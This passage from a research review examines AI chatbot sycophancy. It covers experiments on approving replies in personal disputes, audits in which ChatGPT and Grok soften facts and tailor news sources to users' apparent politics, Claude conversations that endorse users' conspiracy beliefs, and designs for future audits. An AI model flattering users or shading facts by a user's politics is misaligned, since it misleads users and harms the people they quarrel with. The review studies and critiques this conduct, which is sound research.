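Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, such as one over announcing a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. They read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

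| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real past dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

In the live chat, people who received approval felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than people who received disapproval. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because participants had no history with the other person and knew only what they had just read.

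A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Labelling the reply as human made people trust it more but didn't change how much approval affected their judgements. A flattering friend might therefore do as much harm as a flattering chatbot, and the main concern is how often each flatters. In the live chats, the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving one.

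None of these experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. In the live chat, the alternative was a chatbot instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The approving version was fairly realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved at similar rates when they continued the same conversations. However, few people use a chatbot that condemns them.

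The live experiment also doesn't show who should have apologised, because Cheng and colleagues chose minor, ambiguous conflicts in which either person might have had a good case. Some participants may have been right to feel more justified, and someone who habitually apologises to an unkind partner could benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong.

Warnings seem to change people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot but not the effect of its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes another experiment on personal conflicts, with labels ranging from a plain notice that the adviser was an AI to a warning about sycophancy and its effects on relationships. The plain notice had no detectable effect. The stronger labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to return to it, but none of the labels meaningfully increased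 their willingness to repair the relationship or made them feel less in the right. This casts doubt on the remedy in Chandra and colleagues' model, where a warned user discounts agreeable replies, because real users may rate the chatbot as less trustworthy and still accept its advice.

### Three weeks of personal advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use, because people who ask a chatbot for advice often return to it and also talk to friends. Their five preregistered studies, which fixed the main analyses in advance, covered 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, which used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. This comparison separates the effects of approval and criticism better than Cheng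 and colleagues' experiments do.

The first two studies looked at what people want from an adviser. Participants wanted emotional support and validation much more from people close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD), but wanted practical information about equally from both. After a conversation, they rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one on the two things they preferred to get from people close to them, emotional support (by 0.54 SD) and validation (by 0.73 SD), but not on information.

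In the third study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

The fourth study lasted three weeks and began with 1,400 American adults who matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The analysis covered 1,364 of them. Participants were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on topics they chose from a list, mostly about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

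| Outcome | Difference between sycophantic and neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (0.19 SD) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
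| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.20 SD, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The satisfaction result also needs replication more than the advice result, because Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it as exploratory.

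People didn't withdraw from their friends or feel less understood by them, but they felt more understood by the chatbot. This narrowed the gap between the chatbot and their friends on that measure from 0.56 points to 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seem less satisfying by comparison. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but can't establish it, because they randomised the type of chatbot and not how understood people felt.

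The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, but the results for advice and satisfaction come from surveys during the three weeks. The trial therefore shows that a sycophantic chatbot had worse effects than a neutral one, but not that people would have been more satisfied with no chatbot.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that talking once to the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one did. This weakens the case that sycophancy turns people against each other, though someone can feel more justified and less inclined to apologise without blaming the other person any more.

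### From individual users to society

These changes would have to last to affect society. Cheng and colleagues measured outcomes in the same session as the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the shift towards taking advice from the chatbot appeared early and persisted for three weeks, but people used the chatbot throughout, and nobody measured how much of the shift remained after they stopped. In the toy model of accumulation, an effect that levels off quickly would mean little of each push carries over, but three weeks is too short to tell a plateau from slow growth.

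In the trial, people with stronger social networks were not significantly less affected by the chatbot on any of the main outcomes, although friends might counteract it by objecting where it approves. Time with friends didn't fall, so friends still had chances to object, but people who feel they have already talked enough may not mention the quarrel to them. A better test would have some participants discuss a conflict with the chatbot and then with a friend, and measure whether their willingness to apologise recovered.

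Intentions are also weaker evidence than behaviour. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the closest measure to behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. But nobody received these messages, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which may have prompted those who felt justified to argue their case. There is some reason to take intentions seriously, since a 2025 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

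If people did behave as they wrote, the effect on quarrels could be larger than the effect on individuals. Suppose a quarrel ends when at least one of the two people admits fault, and each decides independently. If each has a 75% chance of admitting fault, about 6% of quarrels stay unresolved (0.25 × 0.25). If a chatbot tells both that they were right and each person's chance falls to 50%, 25% stay unresolved. Doubling the share of people who don't admit fault therefore quadruples the share of unresolved quarrels. This is only an illustration, and real quarrels also end because people forget them or a relative steps in. To measure the effect, researchers could randomise the advice one person receives and ask both people a month later whether they have made up.

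### Whether people prefer agreement

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than disapproving ones, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the adviser. In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. But in the economic experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one.

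Most of this may be because the experiments compared sycophancy with different alternatives. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study compared approval with condemnation, while those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study compared it with neutral or challenging replies. In the economic experiment, the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, so participants were judging the effect of making it more so.

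The task probably matters too. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is far more important after a quarrel with a partner than when estimating a tax bill. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites other studies in which the effect of agreement on trust depended on the task and on how the chatbot expressed its agreement.

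An experiment could separate these explanations by offering the same neutral, ordinary and extra-sycophantic chatbots for both kinds of problem. If people preferred the extra-sycophantic version only for personal problems, companies would have a commercial reason to increase sycophancy in the conversations where other people bear some of the harm. Letting users choose a personality, as OpenAI proposed in 2025, would do little to protect those people if most users picked the flattering one.

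## Audits and usage records of deployed chatbots

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the questions people discussed with the chatbots and gave the chatbots instructions on how to respond. To learn what ordinary products do, researchers have posed as users with different politics, analysed records of real conversations, and looked for changes in what people write online.

### How ChatGPT and Grok answer people with different politics

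In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and xAI's Grok tell users different things depending on the users' politics. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the users. It took on five personas, ranging from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist, and wrote as each in a warm, curious or confrontational tone. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations of persona and tone 100 times, covering immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users argued for their opinions but never stated their ideology. The ChatGPT model was GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's newest when the conversations took place in early 2026. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared that March.

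The audit mainly measured which news sources the chatbot recommended, whether it came to agree with the user, and how confident it was in facts. To test for agreement, the simulated user tried to win the chatbot over, and ended the conversation with one code word if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged that it never would. To test confidence, every simulated user asked the same questions at the end of each session, such as how confident we can be, from 0 to 100, that the 2020 US elections were secure.

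In the best-known result, reported in *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards endorsing the simulated user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. GPT-4o reviewed the transcripts and, for most combinations of persona, tone and topic, classified the users as having held their position in more than 85% of conversations.

This figure is weaker evidence of pandering than it seems, because many of the opinions in the scripts don't conflict. On vaccines, the mainstream liberal persona believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine safety, and the populist persona believed that people have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot could agree with both without pandering. The program that judged whether the chatbot had agreed was also trying to persuade it, and may have counted too many replies as agreement.

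The factual questions are a better test, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Both chatbots stated the same facts more or less confidently depending on the persona. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave the most conservative persona an explicit "no" about 60–70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the most conservative persona. The other answers to conservatives usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence, or said that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. Those statements are accurate, but they leave more room for doubt than a plain "no".

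On two other open-ended questions, the chatbots hardly adapted their answers. ChatGPT rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good almost every time, whichever persona asked, and it attributed global warming to human activity with no discernible difference by the persona's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots hedge where they can without stating something plainly false. If so, pandering would be most common on disputed questions, which are also the hardest to fact-check.

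The largest differences were in the news outlets the chatbots recommended. Grok gave 60% of its recommendations for outlets that AllSides, a media-rating service, places on the left to the most liberal persona and 3% to the most conservative. For outlets on the right, the most liberal persona received 2% and the most conservative 52%. Equal treatment would have given each of the five personas 20% in both cases. ChatGPT also matched news sources to the user, though it recommended liberal and centrist ones more widely. These recommendations could matter more than the conversation itself, because someone who follows them will keep getting news from those outlets long after the chat ends.

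### Scripted users and fair adaptation

Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users wrote more coherently and argued in a more organised way than most people do, which made their politics easier to infer. They therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound. The simulated users were also trying to persuade the chatbot, whereas someone who asks about voter fraud may only want to know whether it happens. However, the simulated users could reveal their politics only within a single session. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations could infer a real user's views more accurately, so the upper bound may not apply to products with memory.

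How users write seems to matter as well as their politics. In *Large Language Models and Polarization*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Tarimanishvili (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. The chatbots agreed with and validated users more, and challenged them less, when users wrote in more extreme terms or sought confirmation. Whether users were on the left or the right made little difference once the analysis accounted for other factors. If deployed chatbots behave this way, an audit whose personas all argue forcefully will find more pandering than one whose personas ask open questions.

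It is also unclear how much adaptation is acceptable. The most liberal persona received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food restaurants, about twice an equal share. This may be a stereotype, but it is unlikely to polarise a country. Adaptation can also be useful, as when a good teacher explains inflation differently to a shopkeeper and an economics student. Requiring identical answers for everyone would prevent this as well as pandering.

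A more sensible standard would let a chatbot adapt its examples and vocabulary to the user, but not its confidence in a fact or which important evidence it mentions. People who ask how immigration affects wages should get the same main findings whatever the chatbot has guessed about their politics, unless they request one side's case. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, which described a trade-off between responding helpfully to users' directions and staying neutral. Cen, discussing the findings with Fortune, suggested that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape the conversation from there.

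To apply such a standard, an auditor needs a reference answer, such as the chatbot's reply to the same question after a conversation about gardening. The closest equivalent in the audit by Bisbee and colleagues is the reply to the centrist persona. When asked about illegal voting, ChatGPT gave liberals a flat "no" about as often as it did centrists, and softened its answer only for conservatives. This one-sided adaptation could still widen disagreement over facts, because the people most likely to believe the claim would get the weakest correction.

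### Partisan wording in real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues also looked for pandering in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free website. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that the American left and right use for the same thing, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". They scored the user's and the chatbot's wording in each political conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms), leaving out conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

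Across the 7,674 conversations analysed, a user score one point higher was associated with a chatbot score 0.32 points higher. Adjusting for topic, country and model did not change this figure. It rose to 0.42 in comparisons between conversations by the same user, which suggests that ChatGPT was responding to what the user wrote in each conversation rather than to a lasting trait of the user.

These results show that real users' wording affects the chatbot's wording, but they are poor evidence that the chatbot agrees with its users. If someone asks whether illegal immigrants commit more crime, the reply "illegal immigrants don't commit more crime" would count as adopting the user's framing. Bisbee and colleagues call the result a lower bound, because most conversations were short and revealed little about the user's politics. As a measure of agreement, it might equally be an overestimate,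 since people often repeat each other's terms out of courtesy or for clarity. The users were also unrepresentative. In several hundred thousand conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative.

### Answers that differ but still moderate

Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis in the Financial Times, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, seems to point the other way. He used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and social beliefs to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations. The responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* He found that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts.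 Hvylya reported that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts.

Burn-Murdoch did the analysis in about a week with a dataset he had used before, so the "nudge" is presumably the difference between the chatbots' positions and the respondents', not a change in anyone's opinion. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Other research partly supports the idea that chatbots inform people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which researching issues such as immigration with a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did. It adds that people who learn from a chatbot's summaries may gain shallower knowledge than those who search the web.

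Both findings could be true, because a chatbot can lean towards each user's view and still be more moderate than the user. Suppose two hardliners are at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot gives them answers at 35 and 65. Someone comparing the answers would see the 30-point difference and call it pandering. But each answer is 25 points closer to the middle than its reader, so if people move towards what they read, the two hardliners end up closer together. If the chatbot gave the same answers to moderates at 45 and 55, it would push them apart.

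Whether adaptation polarises people therefore depends on how extreme the answer is compared with the reader's views. Michaud and Jansson's model of tailored messages has the same condition. The WildChat slope of 0.32 is well below 1, so ChatGPT's wording was on average less partisan than the user's. This is consistent with Burn-Murdoch's result, but word counts measure position only crudely, and noise in users' scores would lower the slope. Bisbee and colleagues measured how answers differed between personas, but not how extreme each answer was compared with the persona's own opinion.

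The choice of chatbot could also preserve part of the gap. If conservatives mostly used Grok and liberals mostly used ChatGPT, each group would be drawn towards a different moderate position. Their views would become less extreme but wouldn't fully converge.

### Rare events in 1.5 million conversations

An audit with scripted users can't show how often a problem arises in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

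To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries. A small model first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: the chatbot distorting the user's view of reality, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, and taking over personal decisions. These ratings measured potential harm. For moderate and severe cases, the model also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

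| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of a distorted view of reality | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality through sycophantic validation, and it rarely made up false information. In some conversations it agreed, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", that family members or government agencies were conspiring against the user. In others it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Users mostly sought this validation and built on it, and the distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on. Chandra and colleagues' model contains the same loop, in which the user's belief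 influences the evidence she then receives.

The risk was most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about society and culture, the category closest to politics. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. They consider the 100 million figure conservative, but the calculation assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users.

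The total also counts conversations, not people. At 76,000 a day, there would be about 28 million bad conversations in a year. If 28 million people had one each, that would be a slight influence on a large part of the population. If 76,000 people had one every day, it would be a serious problem for a group the size of a small city. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell from their data which of these is happening.

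Mistakes by the rating model matter more when the event is rare. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is good but allows some confusion between "moderate" and "severe". If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 (0.05%) as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. The first model also caused errors in the other direction by discarding about a tenth of the conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk or showed a comparable sign of vulnerability or dependence.

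Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that relied on users' approval would get little warning, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o episode.

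### What conversation logs leave out

The study's scale is suited to finding dramatic failures, but answers that it would rate as harmless could also cause polarisation. Sharma and colleagues class sycophancy about minor matters as only mild distortion, and they exclude mild cases from their headline figures. The accurate but selective answers about immigration might not even count as mild distortion.

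A log also can't show what the user believed before the conversation. Someone who writes "this makes so much sense" after Claude supports a theory about their neighbours may have just adopted it or may have held it for years. Their beliefs afterwards are equally hard to establish. Sharma and colleagues could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to return to tell the chatbot. The researchers therefore regard their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound. They found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with the user's own values, but they point out that people can change in this way without noticing.

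Logs also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A man who ends a relationship after Claude calls his girlfriend manipulative might have ended it anyway, or asked a friend who would have said the same. The log doesn't include his girlfriend's view either.

### Political discussion on Reddit

Researchers can use public forums to look for effects on a whole community, including people who never use a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, in the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected almost 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on how often it used phrases typical of Democrats or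 Republicans in Congress.

Opinions expressed online vary with the season, so Wang and colleagues used the same months one year earlier as a comparison. They subtracted the change around 30 November 2021 from the change around ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. Liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 points further left after the launch, and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 points further right. The gap between them grew by 0.0056 points on a scale two points long. Wang and colleagues describe this as enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, which is possible because most comments score very close to zero.

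The results for the separate years give a different impression. The changes below are sums of the published estimates, and a plus sign means a move to the right.

| | Change in winter 2021–22, before ChatGPT | Change in winter 2022–23, at its launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

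The two sides barely moved when ChatGPT was released. Nearly all the estimated polarisation comes from the previous winter, when they seemed to move closer together.

That earlier movement may be an artefact of the study's design. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal or conservative by their average score from 1 June to 1 December 2021, a period that includes the autumn of the comparison year. An author who happened to use several Republican phrases that autumn would count as conservative, and their later comments would probably be closer to their usual, more moderate level. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make the two sides appear to converge in December 2021, just after the classification period ended, but not in December 2022, when the classification was already a year old. The difference between the two years would then look like polarisation that began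 at ChatGPT's launch.

Regression to the mean should be strongest among people who wrote few comments, because chance affects their averages more. The estimated polarisation was almost four times as large among less active authors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater use of ChatGPT, since these authors' comments became longer and more like machine-written text relative to the previous year. But their comments didn't get any longer during the winter of the launch itself.

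Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no polarisation before the real launch. Those tests would probably miss this problem, because it produces an apparent convergence in 2021. A better check would be to classify authors by comments that are not used elsewhere in the analysis. Until somebody does that, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT polarised the forum.

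To study how ChatGPT might have affected discussions, Wang and colleagues separately used a detection program to identify comments that ChatGPT had probably written. These comments leaned more than human replies towards the side of the post they answered, whichever side their author usually took. That resembles sycophancy, and it would reinforce opinions when people reply to their own side but soften them when they reply to the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the detection program can make mistakes. A score based on phrases also doesn't show whether a reply repeats an opponent's words to support or rebut them.

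Comments also became less hostile after the launch, in every group of commenters that Wang and colleagues examined. This change does appear in the winter of 2022–23 itself, so the problem with classification doesn't explain it. But the US midterm elections were on 8 November 2022, and people may have become calmer after the campaign. The comparison year had no midterms, so subtracting it wouldn't remove that effect. Polite wording is also only indirect evidence about affective polarisation, because someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an angry comment may dislike the other party as much as before.

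### Connecting answers to opinions

Researchers could show that a deployed chatbot polarises its users, or brings them together, only if they knew what the users believed beforehand, what the chatbot told them and what they believed later. None of these studies has data on all three.

| Study | User's opinion beforehand | Chatbot's answers | User's opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues, simulated users | Assigned by the researchers | Recorded | None, as the users weren't real |
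| Bisbee and colleagues, WildChat | Guessed from wording | Recorded | Unknown |
| Sharma and colleagues | Known only if the user mentions it | Recorded and rated by a model | Known only if the user mentions it |
| Wang and colleagues | Estimated from earlier comments | Not recorded | Estimated from later comments |

The studies can't simply be combined, because they cover different people, products and years. For example, Bisbee and colleagues found that GPT-4o softened a fact for conservatives in 2026, but the Reddit data end in early 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer, but it used modified versions of GPT-4o and studied personal advice, not politics.

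*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal with no data yet, describes a more direct test. Researchers would randomly assign 600 to 900 adults to use a chatbot freely, use one instructed to present several perspectives, or continue without one. Surveys at the start, after three months and after six months would measure their positions on eight to ten policies and their feelings about the other party. If free use made people more polarised than using the balanced chatbot did, that would suggest sycophancy was responsible. If both chatbots reduced polarisation compared with no chatbot, that would support Burn-Murdoch's view. According to the proposal, no long-term field experiment has adequately tested either possibility.

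With 200 to 300 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 to 0.28 SD. That is larger than the effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, so the study could miss a small change in political opinion. People in the group without a chatbot might also use one on their own. To protect privacy, the study would by default record only the topics of conversations, not their content. If users' opinions drifted apart, the researchers would know that they had asked about immigration, for example, but not whether the chatbot had told the two sides different things.

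## What an audit of a whole system would have to do

To show that a chatbot pushes its users' opinions further apart, researchers need to compare its users with a similar group of people who used something else. Even complete records of users' opinions and the chatbot's answers would not be enough without this comparison. Social scientists have made such comparisons in experiments on social media feeds, and most of the problems they met would recur with chatbots.

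### The effect and the comparison

Whether a chatbot polarises people depends on what they would otherwise have used. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people closer together than no advice did, but balanced advice might have brought them closer still. An auditor therefore has to specify the comparison at the start. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no chatbot would show the overall effect of chatbots on a society. Comparing them with people who use a search engine would show the effect of switching from search to a chatbot. Comparing two versions of the same chatbot, one less sycophantic than the other, would isolate the effect of sycophancy.

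Comparing two versions of the chatbot is probably the best way to start, because every participant keeps a working product and the developer could act on the result by changing the model. This comparison can't show whether people would be better off with neither version, so it would still be worth including a smaller group without a chatbot.

The auditor then has to score each person's movement by whether it leads away from the middle or towards it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a move from 70 to 73 and a move from 30 to 27 both count as +3, because both lead away from the middle. A move from 30 to 33 counts as −3. If the chatbot group averages 1 point more than the comparison group in both camps, the chatbot has widened the gap between the camps by 2 points. Without this scoring, the two camps' movements would cancel out, as opposite slants do in an average of scored answers.

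A single regression can separate polarisation from a general drift to one side:

opinion after = a + b × opinion before + c × T + h × T × opinion before

Each opinion is a distance from the midpoint, negative on the left and positive on the right. T is 1 for people assigned to the chatbot and 0 for the comparison group. c is the shift that both camps share, and h is the extra movement away from the midpoint, as a proportion of the starting distance. If h is 0.02, this extra movement puts someone who started 30 points from the midpoint 0.6 points further out.

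Regression to the mean made the Reddit study of ChatGPT's launch hard to interpret, but it would not bias this comparison. As long as the auditor records everyone's side before randomly assigning them to groups, both groups would drift back toward the average equally. Noise in the first survey would still shrink the estimate of h, by about a fifth if noise makes up a fifth of the variation in answers. Asking that survey's questions twice, some days apart, would reduce this error.

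### Real questions with the histories swapped

Before recruiting thousands of people, an auditor can check fairly cheaply whether the chatbot's answers depend on who is asking. The auditor takes questions that consenting users really asked and puts each one to the chatbot again with three backgrounds: the user's own stored history, the history of somebody with opposite views, and no history. Chatbots vary their wording by chance, so the auditor needs several answers for each combination. Asking 2,000 questions five times with each background produces 30,000 answers. Since the question stays the same, any systematic difference in the answers between backgrounds must come from the stored history.

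A grader who doesn't know which background produced which answer would then score what share of the arguments supports each side, how confidently the answer states facts, and whether it leaves out important evidence. The grader should also place the answer and the user's own view on the same scale, because an answer that leans towards a hardliner's view may still be milder than that view.

This method would improve on audits with simulated users, whose scripted opinions are neater than real ones. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that most audits test a chatbot with no memory of the user and so miss the effects of personalisation. The method answers this criticism only in part, because an auditor can replay just the opening question of a conversation. The user's second message was a response to the original answer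 and may make no sense after a different one. Replaying questions in their original wording would also miss any slant that the wording causes, so auditors should also ask some of them as the other side would phrase them.

If the answers barely differ, the chatbot is probably not using stored histories to pander, at least in its first answers. Even large differences would not show whether the answers change anyone's opinions.

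### Conversations linked to surveys

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran experiments that linked what people saw on Facebook and Instagram to their survey answers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which 23,377 Facebook users joined through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook demoted all posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of a random half of them. Participants could answer two surveys beforehand and three during the experiment, and Facebook recorded what appeared in their feeds.

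The share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, but none of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. These measures included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

This counts against the idea that hearing from one's own side polarises people, but Nyhan and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Politics made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw. Neutral sources, rather than opposing ones, replaced much of the demoted content. Participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts that still reached them. For ethical reasons, the experiment only reduced like-minded content, so an increase might still have polarised people.

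A chatbot trial could have all of these problems. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the auditor has to record how many political ones each participant has. People given a less agreeable version might ask more leading questions to get the answer they want, or take their politics to another chatbot. The auditor could find the leading questions in the logs, but would need a survey or a record of other apps to detect the use of another chatbot.

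To connect the chatbot's answers with users' opinions, the auditor needs more than the list of topics that *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes to record, but may not need the full text. A model could read each conversation, as in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and pass on only scores for slant and agreement. Participants would still know that something was reading their messages, and some might avoid mentioning politics or quarrels. Volunteers also differ from other users. The Facebook participants used the site more than most people and saw more like-minded content, so Nyhan and colleagues had to weight their answers to represent users in general.

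### When the comparison changes midway

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, over the same three months. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content almost in half, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The chronological feed did not significantly reduce polarisation in feelings about the other party or in views on issues.

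The dispute that followed was about the comparison group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the normal feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. The original paper didn't mention these changes. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during an overlapping period. They concluded that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the algorithmic feed's apparent advantage, but acknowledged that the two periods don't match exactly and that the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently.

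The random assignment still gave a fair comparison between the chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running that autumn, but not between the chronological feed and Facebook's feed in an ordinary month. The effect on the polarisation result is less clear, because Bagchi and colleagues measured news viewing, not attitudes.

Chatbots probably change even more often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and once changed the model's standing instructions overnight. A six-month trial of "the chatbot as deployed" might therefore test several different versions. The auditor would need a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its memory, and ideally a group of participants who use one fixed version throughout. Social media companies keep no public register of such changes, and Bagchi and colleagues note that outsiders don't know exactly when most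 of the 63 were made or what effects they had.

### Who gets which version

An audit needs random assignment as well as logs and surveys, because people who discuss immigration with a chatbot every evening differ in other ways from people who don't. The simplest method is to randomly assign individual users. A developer can keep a random set of consenting users, called a holdout, on the less sycophantic version while everyone else gets the normal one. Companies already run A/B tests this way, though they usually measure clicks and usage rather than opinions.

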